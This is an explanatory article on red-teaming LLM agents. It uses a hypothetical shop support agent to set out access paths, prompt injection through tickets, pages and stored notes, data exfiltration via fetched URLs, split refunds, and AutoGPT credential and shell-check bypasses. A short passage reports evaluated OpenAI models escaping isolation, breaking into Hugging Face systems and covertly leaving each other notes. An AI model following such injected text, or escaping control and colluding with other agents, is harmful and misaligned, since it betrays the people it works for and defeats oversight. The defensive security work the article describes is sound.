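# Red-teaming LLM agent systems: from access paths to ranked attack hypotheses and the tests that settle them

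## What an adversarial review of an agent system is

An adversarial review examines a system from the attacker's side. The reviewers write down what the system must never do, look for ways somebody could make it happen, and find out which ones work. Security teams often call this red-teaming. An *agent system* is a language model together with the tools, data, memory, credentials and code through which it acts.

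The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it checks its output for requests to use a tool (a function such as "send an email"), runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, determine what the functions can reach. Memory is whatever the system saves in one session and feeds to the model in a later one.

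### The support agent

A hypothetical customer-support agent at an online shop reads tickets, which anyone can send, and knowledge-base articles, which the shop's staff edit, as well as web pages it fetches and notes it stored in earlier sessions. Its five tools let it look up an account, issue a refund, fetch a URL, email the sender of the ticket, and write a note that later sessions will read. Only refunds above £100 need a person's approval. The agent reaches customer records with a single service token, a credential that belongs to the software rather than to any one customer and can read every account.

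The places where strangers' material meets the shop's own matter most to a reviewer of this system. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. A ticket crosses one when it enters the model's input, because that input also contains the shop's instructions. A refund request crosses another when it passes from the model to the payment code. The boundary at the agent's notes is easier to overlook. If the agent copies a sentence from a stranger's ticket into a note, it reads that sentence the next day as its own record, and the note may not show where the sentence came from.

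*Prompt injection* is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. This can happen because the model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's ticket as one run of text. Training can make the model less likely to obey instructions in the ticket, but it does not enforce a separation between the two. In the support agent, such text could be in a ticket, a fetched page, an article or a stored note.

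### Actions and answers

Much of the testing of language models concerns their answers. The tester sends prompts, and a judge decides whether each response is acceptable. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the usual measure, the attack success rate, as the share of prompts that draw a "jailbroken" response, one that breaks the rules the model should follow.

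A reviewer of the support agent has to check what happened to the money or the data, rather than what the reply said, because that is where the harm lies. The agent could write a polite, harmless reply while refunding an order that nobody returned, and a judge who saw only the reply would pass it. It could also announce a £5,000 refund that the payment code never made, which would embarrass the shop but cost it nothing directly. Srivastava and colleagues make the related point that the security of models that read email, browse and operate tools depends on monitoring their reasoning and actions as well as their outputs.

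The cause of the harm can differ too. A ticket might induce the model to look up another customer's account and email the details to the ticket's sender. In that case, the tools worked as their programmers intended, and the fault lay in how the model used them. Alternatively, the code that files incoming tickets might open attachments with an outdated library that has a known vulnerability. An attacker could then get into the system before the model reads anything, and testing with clever prompts would not reveal the vulnerability.

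Many cases involve both the model and the software around it. If the payment code requires approval only for individual refunds over £100, the model can request three £90 refunds on one order without approval, because the programmer didn't make the code check the total. A reviewer therefore has to treat the model and the software as one system, using a method much older than language models.

### The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology

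In the early 1970s, security analysts had few established ways to examine an operating system. Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) called the existing techniques "quite primitive" in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, a RAND Corporation paper. These techniques relied on penetration testing, which then meant searching a system's source materials by hand for weaknesses.

The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology gave that work an order. It came from System Development Corporation, a California firm that tested its clients' computers. Its fullest statement is a guideline that Clark Weissman wrote for the US Navy in 1992, which appears in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995). Weissman traced the method to his own 1973 paper, but Irvine and Levin, in *Teaching Security Engineering Principles*, name Richard Linde as the developer and say Weissman described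 it further. Linde's conference paper on penetration came out in 1975, after Weissman's, but both men wrote for the same firm, so it is perhaps safest to credit the firm.

An ordinary functional test checks that a system does what its specification says. A penetration tester looks for capabilities that nobody specified, so there is no document to derive the tests from. Weissman's solution was to have the tester write one. The tester supposes that a particular flaw exists, describes it as though it were a feature, and derives a test from the description. Weissman defines a flaw as a demonstrated, undocumented capability that someone can exploit to violate the security policy, so the policy has to come first. For the support agent, it might include the rule that no customer's details go to anyone else. Without such a rule, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an unexpected behavior was a flaw.

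Before the review begins, the team also defines the attacker's starting position and a stopping point, since a search for flaws has no natural end. The review then proceeds in four stages.

The first is *generation*, in which the team studies the design and the code, then meets to attack the system on paper. Weissman lists ten productive places to start, with flaws in similar systems at the top. Another is the interface between two unlike components, which often has gaps because managers seldom make anyone responsible for designing it. The interface between a language model and a payment system seems like a modern example. The team writes each suspected flaw on a one-page sheet. Much of the search concerns what Weissman calls the security perimeter, the line between the system's trusted core and its users' programs, because an attacker can exploit a flaw inside the core only by crossing that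 line or making it malfunction. The concept of a trust boundary descends from this idea.

In the second stage, *confirmation*, the team ranks the sheets, checks the more promising ones against the code and documents, and runs live tests on a few. Each hypothesis ends up as true, false or untested.

The next step is *generalisation*, and a case from the University of Michigan shows what it adds. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, 1980) reports how a graduate class used the method on the university's main time-sharing system, with the computing centre's full cooperation. Certain system routines stored their results at addresses listed by the user's program. A routine checked that every address was in the user's own memory before it stored anything, but the list itself was also in the user's memory. The routine's first result could therefore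 overwrite an address that had already passed the check, so that the second result was written to a protected area.

The students found the same flaw in several routines and traced it to a general mistake, which was that the system checked a value at one moment and used it at a later one. A reviewer can look for the same mistake in the support agent. The shop makes it if a member of staff approves a refund of £150 and the payment code then rereads the amount from a record that the agent can still edit.

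Testers can also combine confirmed flaws into a single attack. Weissman calls this "beading" and describes a case in which three flaws, each harmless alone, together gave testers control of the whole machine.

The last stage is *elimination*. The testers recommend repairs, or external safeguards where repair is impractical, and someone then retests the repaired system in case the repairs introduced new flaws. Teachers of the method now tend to treat this stage as optional. UC Davis' *Lecture 20* (2025) usually leaves it to the designers and implementers, on the ground that testers are not the best people to fix what they find.

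### Why most tests stayed on paper

Weissman wanted most of the testing to be thought experiments. His model was Galileo, who argued, without dropping anything, that heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate. If a lopsided dumbbell broke in two as it fell, no new force would act on the heavier piece, so it would not speed up. A security tester can reason the same way. The Michigan students saw that the routine checked the addresses and then let its own output change them. This gave them good reason to believe in the flaw before they ran anything, and they needed only a simple test program to confirm it.

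Part of his argument was the work that live testing takes. Somebody has to design, write and run each test, so a tester gets through fewer hypotheses. A successful test may also delete files or crash the machine, so the team needs a separate copy of the system to work on.

Weissman's other reason was that break-ins distract testers. In the early 1980s, a government agency challenged a team to reach a dummy file on a system that the agency thought was well protected. Within an hour, the testers had found the flaws they expected and planted code to bypass the access controls. The code was off by a few bytes and set a printer running without end, so they had to repair it from a second terminal while the agency's observer watched. The agency then stopped the exercise, convinced that it needed a serious assessment. Weissman objected to the goal because a team that has to reach a particular file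 spends time debugging its attack when it could be looking for the next flaw.

He did allow that a live test is often the fastest way to settle a hypothesis that is complex or depends on timing. His preference for analysis before live testing has lasted. In *Lecture 23*, Bishop (2026) still has students look at the code first and notes that a live experiment "may be unneeded". UC Davis likewise prefers demonstrating a flaw from the analysis to exploiting it, and observes that such a demonstration is usually enough when the flaw lies in the specification, the design or how people operate the system.

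Neither kind of test can show that a system has no flaws. Weissman conceded that his method reveals little about flaws that nobody has discovered, and Irvine and Levin call it a useful framework that does not guarantee completeness.

### When one component varies from run to run

A thought experiment about code works because the code can be read, and because the same instructions, starting from the same state, give the same result. With a language model, however, nobody can currently deduce from its billions of numerical parameters whether it will obey a particular sentence in a ticket. The software that runs the model also usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same ticket may produce a refund on one run and a refusal on the next.

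This upsets a rule that the older method could take for granted. UC Davis requires that testers be able to repeat a successful test. With a model in the loop, a repeat may fail although nothing has changed, and what the testers can hope to reproduce is a rate. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate belongs to the session that produced it and may not recur, and they suggest many successive runs to get a ballpark figure. Theirs is a remark in a literature review and not a measurement, but simple arithmetic supports the advice. Suppose the model follows a given injected instruction once in a hundred tries, and that the tries are independent. A single test will then miss the problem 99 times out of 100. An attacker who sends a hundred tickets will succeed at least once with probability

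1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Tickets cost nothing to send, so one failed attack in the test room is very weak evidence that the shop is safe.

Eliminating a weakness also works differently when it lies in the model's behavior. A fix to the payment code holds until somebody edits the code, but rewording the model's instructions or switching to a newer model only changes how often an attack succeeds, so the reviewers have to measure that rate again. This strengthens the view of Srivastava and colleagues that red-teaming has to be repeated, especially after a structural change to the application.

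Much of Weissman's preference for paper still applies, because the model is only one component. The reach of the service token and the £100 rule are set in configuration and code, which a reviewer can read as the Michigan students read theirs. The reviewer can also run a thought experiment that doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour, by assuming that it makes the worst choice open to it and asking what the rest of the system would allow. If the payment code holds every refund above £100 until a person approves it, an attacker cannot get £5,000 in one payment with a persuasive ticket alone, whatever the model does.

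The same exercise is less reassuring about customer records. The token can read every account, and the email tool writes to whoever sent the ticket. Unless the lookup code checks whose account the ticket concerns, only the model's choice prevents a stranger from receiving another customer's details. The reviewers have to run the model to learn how often it chooses badly.

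## Listing the access paths

The concern about customer records came from considering one token and one tool. A reviewer who works only this way will examine whichever paths come to mind, so the review needs a list of access paths before anyone decides which ones to test.

A *source* is a place where an attacker can put content that the system will take in. A *sink* is an operation whose misuse does harm, such as a payment, a file write or an outgoing message. An *access path* is a chain of steps by which content from a source could influence a sink. To list a path, the reviewer only has to show that its steps connect, and can consider later whether the model would do what the attacker wants.

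### The inventory

The reviewer begins by writing down the sources, the sinks, the credentials and everything the system stores.

The main thing to record about each source is who can write to it. Anyone can write a ticket, the shop's staff write the articles, and a fetched page contains whatever its owner put there. The agent writes its own notes, but it may base them on any of the other three. Breaking a source into its parts also helps. A ticket has a subject line, a sender's name and perhaps attachments with filenames, and the software may copy any of these into the model's input. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws of this kind in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. In one, the software pasted a folder's name into the model's standing instructions, so an attacker who controlled the name could add text to those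 instructions.

The support agent's five tools are its sinks.

| Sink | Harm if misused | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | The model receives details of a customer who has nothing to do with the ticket | Unknown until someone reads the lookup code |
| Issue a refund | The shop pays for goods that nobody returned | A person must approve each refund above £100 |
| Fetch a URL | Customer details leave the shop inside the web address | None |
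| Email the ticket's sender | A stranger receives customer details, or a customer receives a fraudulent message from the shop | The tool writes only to the ticket's sender |
| Write a note | Later sessions read a false statement as the agent's own record | None |

Fetching a URL looks like a way of reading, and a reviewer could easily leave it out. But a web address can contain data, and whoever runs the server at the other end can read it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make a web request can pass stolen information to an attacker, even if it only loads an image. (Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".)

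The reviewer records what each credential permits, which may be much more than the tools normally use it for, as with the service token.

Stored state is anything that persists after a session ends. At the shop, this includes the support agent's notes, old tickets, account records and the queue of refunds waiting for approval. The reviewer lists who writes to each one and who reads from it.

### From data flows to twenty pairs

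After the inventory, the reviewer draws the data flows, with a box for each component and an arrow for each movement of data. For the support agent, arrows run from the ticket system, the articles, the web and the notes to the code that assembles the model's input. Others run from the model to the five tools, and from the tools back to the model with their results. The reviewer then marks the arrows that cross a trust boundary.

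All four sources feed the same model, and the model can call any of the five tools, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 source-sink pairs. A different design could have fewer. For example, if a separate model without tools read the web pages and passed on only a price, it would be much harder for a page to influence a refund.

A pair is only a heading, and the reviewer still has to write out the steps beneath it. For the pair of ticket and email, one path runs as follows:

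1. A stranger's ticket enters the model's input.
2. The model asks the lookup tool for another customer's account.
3. The service token lets the tool read that account, and the details enter the model's input.
4. The model puts the details in an email, which the tool sends to the stranger.

Writing out the path shows that the lookup tool is both a sink and a step on the way to the email. It also shows where someone could break the chain, for example by having the lookup code refuse at step 3.

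All 20 pairs run through the model, but some access paths don't. The attachment that exploits an outdated library takes effect before the model reads anything. For each source, the reviewer should therefore also list the ordinary code that handles the content before it reaches the model.

### Direct and indirect paths

A path is *direct* when the attacker uses an interface the system offers them, for example by sending the support agent a ticket. It is *indirect* when the attacker leaves content in material the agent reads later, such as a web page. The same text can arrive by either path, depending on who is using the agent. A ticket is a direct path when the agent is answering its sender, but an indirect one when a member of staff asks the agent to summarise yesterday's tickets, because the agent is then serving the staff member and not the attacker.

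A team that tested only the ticket form would cover five of the 20 pairs. It would miss the other 15, which need different defences. The shop can require people to log in before they send a ticket, and can block abusive accounts, but it has no such control over the author of a web page.

Whichever way the content arrives, the attacker usually lacks permission to do the harmful thing and relies on the agent's permissions instead. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem in a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the user did not.

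A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The operating system in Hardy's story checked the compiler's permission correctly, but could not detect that the compiler was acting at a user's request. The support agent's lookup tool may have the same weakness. A stranger could name an account, and the database would receive only a valid service token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there, so security teams must verify on whose behalf it acts.

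A reviewer can capture this by adding two columns to the list, one for who supplied the content and one for whose authority the sink uses. The two differ for every account lookup. One remedy is for the lookup code to take the account from the ticket sender's login and ignore any account number the model supplies, so that even a confused model couldn't reach anyone else's record.

### Notes that outlive a session

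The notes are listed as both a source and a sink, because the agent reads them and writes to them. A stranger can therefore spread an attack over two days. A ticket on Monday gets the agent to save a false note about which orders qualify for a refund, and a ticket on Tuesday makes an ordinary request that relies on that note. Someone who examined only Tuesday's ticket would find nothing wrong with it.

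Tickets, articles and pages can each influence a note, and a note can influence any of the five sinks, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 paths that take two sessions. One of the five sinks is writing another note, so the false statement can survive into a third session. That adds 15 longer paths, and every further session adds another 15.

The reviewer can keep the list finite by giving each note the trust level of the least trusted material that could have gone into it. A note from a session that read a ticket is therefore treated as text from a stranger, and the five pairs that start from notes cover all the longer chains. Fetched pages need the same treatment within a single session, because a ticket can link to a page that its sender chose.

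Places that nobody designed as memory can work the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its agents had been leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages since May, using a shared credential and without needing to exploit any vulnerability. An inventory of stored state should therefore include every place that two sessions can both write to and read from, whatever its intended purpose.

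### Striking out what cannot happen

The reviewer removes chains that cannot occur. Each removal must be based on something that blocks the chain whatever the model does, such as a line of code, a setting or a missing permission. A belief that the model would refuse is not enough, because refusals vary from run to run.

In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) describes three agent tools that each run a command on the computer. One passes the agent's input straight to the command. Another first replaces the input with a fixed value, which breaks the chain from source to sink, so the reviewer can remove that path from the list. The third compares the input with a list of permitted values. The reviewer must keep that path and note the check, because the presence of a check doesn't establish that it is sufficient.

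For the support agent, we can often rule out an outcome without ruling out the whole pair, as with fetched pages and email. The email tool writes only to the ticket's sender, so an attacker who controls a page but has sent no ticket can't have customer details emailed to them. The page could still lead the agent to send an honest customer a link to a fraudulent site, so the pair stays on the list, and only the outcome where the attacker is emailed customer details is removed.

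An outsider can't edit the knowledge base articles, but an outsider's text can still get into them if the staff write new articles by pasting in passages from common tickets. The permissions won't show whether this happens, so the reviewer has to ask the staff how they work before deleting the five pairs that involve articles. A dishonest employee can use all five, so the reviewer should also say which attacker each deletion applies to.

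Keeping the deleted entries, with the reasons for deleting them, lets the reviewer see which paths a later change reopens, for example if somebody changes the email tool so that it can send to any address.

### Diagrams, trees and checklists

Several established aids help with this work, and they tend to miss different things.

Security teams often use a data-flow diagram to check each trust boundary for the six STRIDE threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Zhang and colleagues did this for OpenClaw and found three main boundaries, at the points where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts the outside network. At each one they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged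 operation follows, and which component handles the transition. At the support agent's refund boundary, the attacker-controlled data would be the amount and order number, the privileged operation would be the payment, and the component would be the payment code.

They also adapted the list. They split tampering in two, because hostile text in the model's input and hostile data in a tool call need different checks. They dropped repudiation because it was unrelated to the weaknesses they were looking for, and denial of service because it shows up only when the system runs. That was reasonable for an audit of source code, but a shop that copied the shortened list would not check whether a flood of tickets could run up a ruinous bill for the model.

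Working through one boundary at a time also makes it easy to miss combinations. Each of the three £90 refunds on a single order is permitted at the payment boundary, and only their total exceeds the £100 limit. An attack tree is better for finding combinations. The reviewer writes the attacker's goal at the top, the ways of reaching it underneath, and the steps each way requires below that, marking which branches are alternatives and which must all succeed. Splitting the refund is a fairly obvious branch under the goal "get more than £100 without approval". However, somebody has to think of the goal first, and trees are awkward for loops such as the one through the notes.

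Willison's "lethal trifecta" is much quicker to apply. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The support agent has all three, so a reviewer knows within a minute that at least one path to data theft needs attention. The test does not cover the refunds, however, because an attacker can take the shop's money without reading any private data. Later that year, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed a newer rule because it also covered actions that change something.

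That rule was Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which covers three properties of an agent: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these within a session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, it should operate under supervision, such as a person's approval. The support agent has all three, and a person sees only the refunds above £100.

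Because the rule applies "within a session", it can miss an attack that passes through notes from one session to another. Suppose the shop divides the work to comply. A morning session reads tickets and writes notes but can't reach any accounts. An afternoon session reads only the notes, looks up accounts and issues refunds. If the shop trusts the notes as its own records, each session has only two properties and complies, but text in a stranger's ticket can still influence a refund. If the shop treats the notes as untrustworthy, the afternoon session has all three properties and correctly requires supervision. So the rule works here only if the reviewer has already traced where the notes come from.

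In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison also objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe. He argued that this combination can do harm even without access to anything private. The fraudulent link in an email to an honest customer would be an example. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions it needs. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

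Checklists of past failures help in a different way, by suggesting rows that the inventory lacks. Weissman put flaws in similar systems at the top of his places to start, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, now collects such flaws for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name ten risks:

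- hijacking of the agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privilege
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

The entry on people's trust adds a path that the grid of 20 pairs does not show, from a stranger's ticket through the approver to a £5,000 refund. The person who approves large refunds may rely on an explanation the agent wrote, and the agent may have taken that explanation from the ticket. The entry on the supply chain would prompt the reviewer to ask who publishes the libraries that the shop's software uses.

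Other entries have no counterpart in this system, which has only one agent and therefore no messages between agents to forge. The ten risks are kinds of failure, so the reviewer still has to find the access paths. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also say they designed the entries in response to incidents, which makes the list a weaker guide to failures nobody has seen yet.

### Extracting paths from code

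The support agent is small enough to map by hand. Real agent software may run to thousands of files, so researchers have started to extract the sources, sinks and connections automatically using static analysis, which examines code without running it.

Cui's program AgentSecGraph first searches the code for sinks, which are sensitive operations such as running a command, writing a file, querying a database or calling an external tool. From each sink, it works backwards through the code to see whether the values used there could have come from something the agent supplies. It then records any trust boundary the data crosses, any check that might restrict the operation, any visible information about privileges, and the kind of effect the operation has on the outside world.

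Cui ran it on 67 public agent projects with 37,542 source files. In about 51 minutes it found 23,866 sensitive operations. It linked 41% of them to a source and found a possible check on 13%. Those figures describe what the analysis could detect, not how much of the code is dangerous. The analysis follows values only through nearby code, so the unlinked operations include some with no source and some whose source it couldn't trace.

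The program found a source for 84% of file writes but only 11% of calls to external tools. It may therefore be less useful for reviewing a support agent, whose refunds and emails are probably closer to tool calls than to file writes. It also recovered no privilege information, so a reviewer checking the lookup tool for a confused deputy would still have to find out by hand what the service token can read.

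Cui calls the results candidates. Cui reproduced 22 behaviors in controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, another was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 did not count as vulnerabilities because of protections or conditions of use. The work is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

Zhang and colleagues started instead from known flaws. They wrote search rules for the patterns behind 229 published security advisories for OpenClaw, 47 for the code-search tool Semgrep and 30 for another called CodeQL. Most of the rules belong to one of five boundaries, each with its own sinks and a yes-or-no question. For outgoing requests, the question is whether the address is safe to contact, and for incoming requests, whether the caller may use the function.

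They then tested the rules on 217 advisories that appeared after the cutoff date. Semgrep's standard rules caught 21.7% of these, and the new rules raised the figure to 66.8%. For CodeQL, the figure rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The standard rules did badly because their authors wrote them for ordinary web applications. Across all the advisories, for example, Semgrep's standard rules caught none of the 15 flaws in which the agent followed a disguised link to a file outside the permitted area.

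These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues counted an advisory as caught if a rule flagged anything in a file that the later repair changed, even the wrong line. The rules also raise many false alarms. On the current version of OpenClaw, each program produced around 3,500 alerts or more, and six of the 50 that the researchers checked were genuine. They tested only OpenClaw, so the rules' performance on other agents is unknown. For now, such tools seem most useful for showing a reviewer where to look.

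### Is the list complete?

The grid of 20 pairs includes every combination of the four listed sources and five sinks, but it can't show whether a source is missing from the list. The support agent's list is missing account records. The lookup tool returns these records, and customers write parts of them, such as their name and delivery instructions. A stranger could open an account and put text in the delivery field for the agent to read the next time it looked up the account. Adding account records as a fifth source brings the grid to 25 pairs.

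The omission is easy to make because looking up an account seems like an action the agent takes, while a ticket seems like input it receives. Treating every tool that returns data as a source until someone has established who can write that data would have prevented it.

The best way to test a claim that the list is complete is to try to refute it. One method is to record everything that enters the model's input during some ordinary sessions, and every operation that follows, then compare the record with the list. A single unlisted item disproves the claim. Finding none is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because ordinary sessions mostly follow ordinary paths. Zhang and colleagues propose similar recording, partly because the source code alone may not show whether a stored memory later returns to the model's instructions.

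Another way is to have two reviewers make separate lists and look at the overlap, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then fishing again. Suppose one reviewer lists 18 paths and the other 15, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 18, or two-thirds. If that reviewer also found about two-thirds of all the paths, the total is

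15 ÷ (12/18) = 22.5.

Together the two reviewers have 18 + 15 − 12 = 21 different paths, so one or two are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all paths are equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. If both reviewers start from the same diagram, they will both miss any paths it omits, and the estimate will be too low.

The OpenClaw audit comes closest to measuring how much a careful list can miss. The better of its rule sets, drawn from 229 known flaws, missed the right files for 54 of 217 later flaws, even by the generous way of counting. The 217 include only flaws that someone had found and published.

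A reviewer can therefore reasonably claim, at most, to have considered every pair of listed sources and sinks for one version of the system and the named attackers. That claim goes out of date quickly. If the shop gave the agent a sixth tool, the reviewer would have five more pairs to consider, and a sixth source if the tool returned text that a stranger could write.

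## Stating an attack hypothesis so that a test can refute it

An entry on the list of access paths means only that content from a source could influence a sink. The reviewer has to turn the path into a claim that a test can refute. An *attack hypothesis* is a claim that a named attacker can use a named access path to cause a named forbidden outcome, under stated preconditions.

Naming a category of attack or a weakness is vaguer than stating a hypothesis. "Prompt injection risk" is a category that applies to every agent that reads strangers' text, so nothing the support agent does in a test could contradict it, and testers can't tell from it whether to watch the emails, the payments or the notes. "The service token is too broad" is a weakness that anyone can check by reading the token's permissions, but it leaves out who could exploit the token and what would happen. If the lookup code checks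 every request against the ticket sender's login, a stranger gets nothing through that tool, however broad the token is.

A bare weakness also tends to turn into advice, such as "narrow the token or you are not secure". Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can prove such advice wrong. A counterexample would be a shop that kept its broad token and was secure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that nothing bad has happened to it so far. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it. New information can therefore add a defence to the shop's list but never remove one. An attack hypothesis is a narrower claim, so a test can sometimes refute it, and the shop can then work on something else.

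### The eight fields

A complete hypothesis has eight fields, shown here for H1, the claim that a stranger's ticket can make the agent email another customer's account data to that stranger.

| Field | Entry for H1 |
|---|---|
| Attacker's position | A stranger who can send tickets and read the replies |
| Source | The text of a ticket |
| Steps | The ticket enters the model's input; the model looks up another customer's account; the details enter its input; it puts them in an email to the ticket's sender |
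| Preconditions | The stranger knows something that identifies the customer, such as an email address; the lookup tool accepts any account the model names |
| Sink | The email tool |
| Forbidden outcome | The ticket's sender receives another customer's account data |
| Confirming observation | A phone number that the testers invented, and stored only in a test customer's record, arrives in the sender's mailbox |
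| Refuting observation | In a session that the stranger's ticket opened, the lookup tool refuses a direct request for the test customer's account |

The testers use an invented phone number because a language model can make up a plausible address, and an email containing a made-up address would look like a leak. They check the mailbox because the agent might describe an email that it never sent. A check like this, separate from both the agent and the attacker, is called a *verifier*. The verifiers in *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked a protected file, the state of a database, an outgoing request or the side effect of a command, depending on the flaw.

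To try to refute the hypothesis, the tester calls the lookup tool directly, bypassing the model. If the tool's code rejects the call because the account does not belong to the ticket's sender, no wording of the ticket can make this attack path work. A refusal by the model would not refute the hypothesis, because the model might not refuse on another attempt.

Weissman had the team define the attacker's position once, in the test plan. The team decided whether the attacker was an insider or an outsider who breaks in, and whether the testers could run their own code inside the system or only send it input. For the support agent, the attacker's position has to be recorded separately for each hypothesis, because different people can write to different sources.

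### Two templates from practice

Weissman's teams recorded each suspected flaw on a one-page Flaw Hypothesis Sheet. It has seven fields: an identifier, a priority, the work needed to demonstrate the flaw, the document that suggested it, a description of the vulnerability, an attack strategy and an assessment. The description has to be short but detailed enough for a colleague to take over the sheet.

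In Weissman's filled-in example, the vendor may have set a password for the security officer's account before delivery, and the customer might still be using it. The suggested strategy is to try typical passwords, such as the account's initials or the vendor's name. According to the assessment, the password was a different obvious word, but the testers confirmed the flaw and gained full control of the machine. Testers may find a better strategy than the one suggested on a sheet, but they have to record what they tried so that nobody repeats it.

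If every guess had failed instead, the vendor might still have set a password that nobody thought of. Weissman's sheet allows for this because its possible assessments are "confirmed", "not confirmed", "partial success" and "not tried". His description of the confirmation stage is blunter, classing each hypothesis as true, false or untested. Failed guesses would justify "not confirmed" but not "false". To justify "false", the testers would need something like an installation program that won't finish until the customer chooses a new password.

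The other template is for software. Liang and colleagues' AgentXploit consists of two AI agents, one of which reads a system's code to find attack paths while the other tries them against a running copy. The first agent writes a record for each path, with these fields:

- whether the path is direct or indirect
- the entry point
- the sensitive operation at the end
- the places in the code that support the path
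- the preconditions
- optionally, a hint about how to exploit it

The record remains a hypothesis until an attempt on the running system passes the external verifier.

One of these records concerns AutoGPT, an open-source agent. Version 0.4.2 had a tool that copied a code repository from a web address chosen by the model. To gain access to private repositories on GitHub, a site that hosts code, the tool inserted the operator's GitHub username and secret key into the address. The path has five steps:

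1. Outside content supplies a repository address.
2. The tool's check accepts it, because the check requires a secure connection but allows any host.
3. The tool inserts the username and key.
4. The software connects to the host in the address.
5. The attacker, who runs that host, receives the username and key.

Each step points to a place in the code or a runtime condition, so a tester knows which value to control and where to watch for the result. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which Liang and colleagues ran for comparison, opened the same file, then moved on to one about image generation. Its report never connected the host the model could choose with the key the tool would send there. Under the study's scoring rule, a general warning that credentials appear in a web address would not have counted as finding the path.

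A second AutoGPT flaw shows why each path needs its own record. A tool checked only the first word of a command and then passed the whole command to the operating system's shell, the program that interprets commands. Codex reported that an attacker could add a second command after a permitted one. AgentXploit recorded two other ways past the check, one through a permitted programming language and one through a second shell started inside the first. If one hypothesis had covered all three paths, a tester who found that the tool blocked added commands might have marked the whole hypothesis false while the other two paths still worked.

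Neither template has a field for the observation that would refute the hypothesis. Without one, a failed test leaves the entry open, because someone can always suggest another input to try.

### Five hypotheses for the support agent

The five hypotheses below cover the support agent's main forbidden outcomes. The confirming tests run the whole agent on a test copy of the shop. Most of the refuting tests bypass the model.

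| Hypothesis | Confirming test | Refuting test |
|---|---|---|
| **H1.** Ticket text makes the agent email another customer's account data to the ticket's sender | The invented phone number arrives in the sender's mailbox | The lookup tool refuses a direct request for the test customer's account |
| **H2.** Ticket text makes the agent put another customer's account data in a URL that it fetches | The number, plain or encoded, appears in the log of a web server that the testers run | The lookup tool refuses, as for H1, or the fetch tool rejects every address outside a fixed list of complete addresses |
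| **H3.** Ticket text leaves a note that causes a refund in another customer's session | The payment records show a refund when the note is present and none when the testers delete it | The code that assembles the model's input withholds the note from the other customer's session |
| **H4.** A customer gets several refunds under £100 that together exceed the limit without approval | The payment records show three refunds of £90 on one order, and nobody approved any of them | The payment code receives the requests directly and holds the second one for approval |
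| **H5.** An altered article causes a refund that policy forbids | The agent refunds an order after the returns period has ended, but does not when the testers restore the original article | The payment code receives the request directly and rejects it because of the date |

A test that fails to refute a hypothesis doesn't necessarily confirm it. For example, if the lookup tool returns the test customer's account, the testers know that the code won't prevent the leak, but they still have to find out whether the model would cause it.

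H1 and H2 depend on the same lookup, so a single line of code could refute both, but only for the attacker they name. Suppose instead that the attacker owns a web page, and an honest customer's ticket leads the agent to read it. The lookup tool correctly returns the customer's own details, and text on the page could make the model put them in a URL that the attacker can read. The shop may therefore claim that a ticket can't extract other customers' data, but not that account data is safe from leaking through the fetch tool. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends developing security claims in general this way, through counterexamples, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems develop.

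H3 and H5 are claims that something *causes* a refund, so their tests compare runs with and without the suspected cause. The agent might have refunded the order anyway, since models sometimes make mistakes without an attacker's help. A single run of each kind would not rule this out, so the testers need to repeat both.

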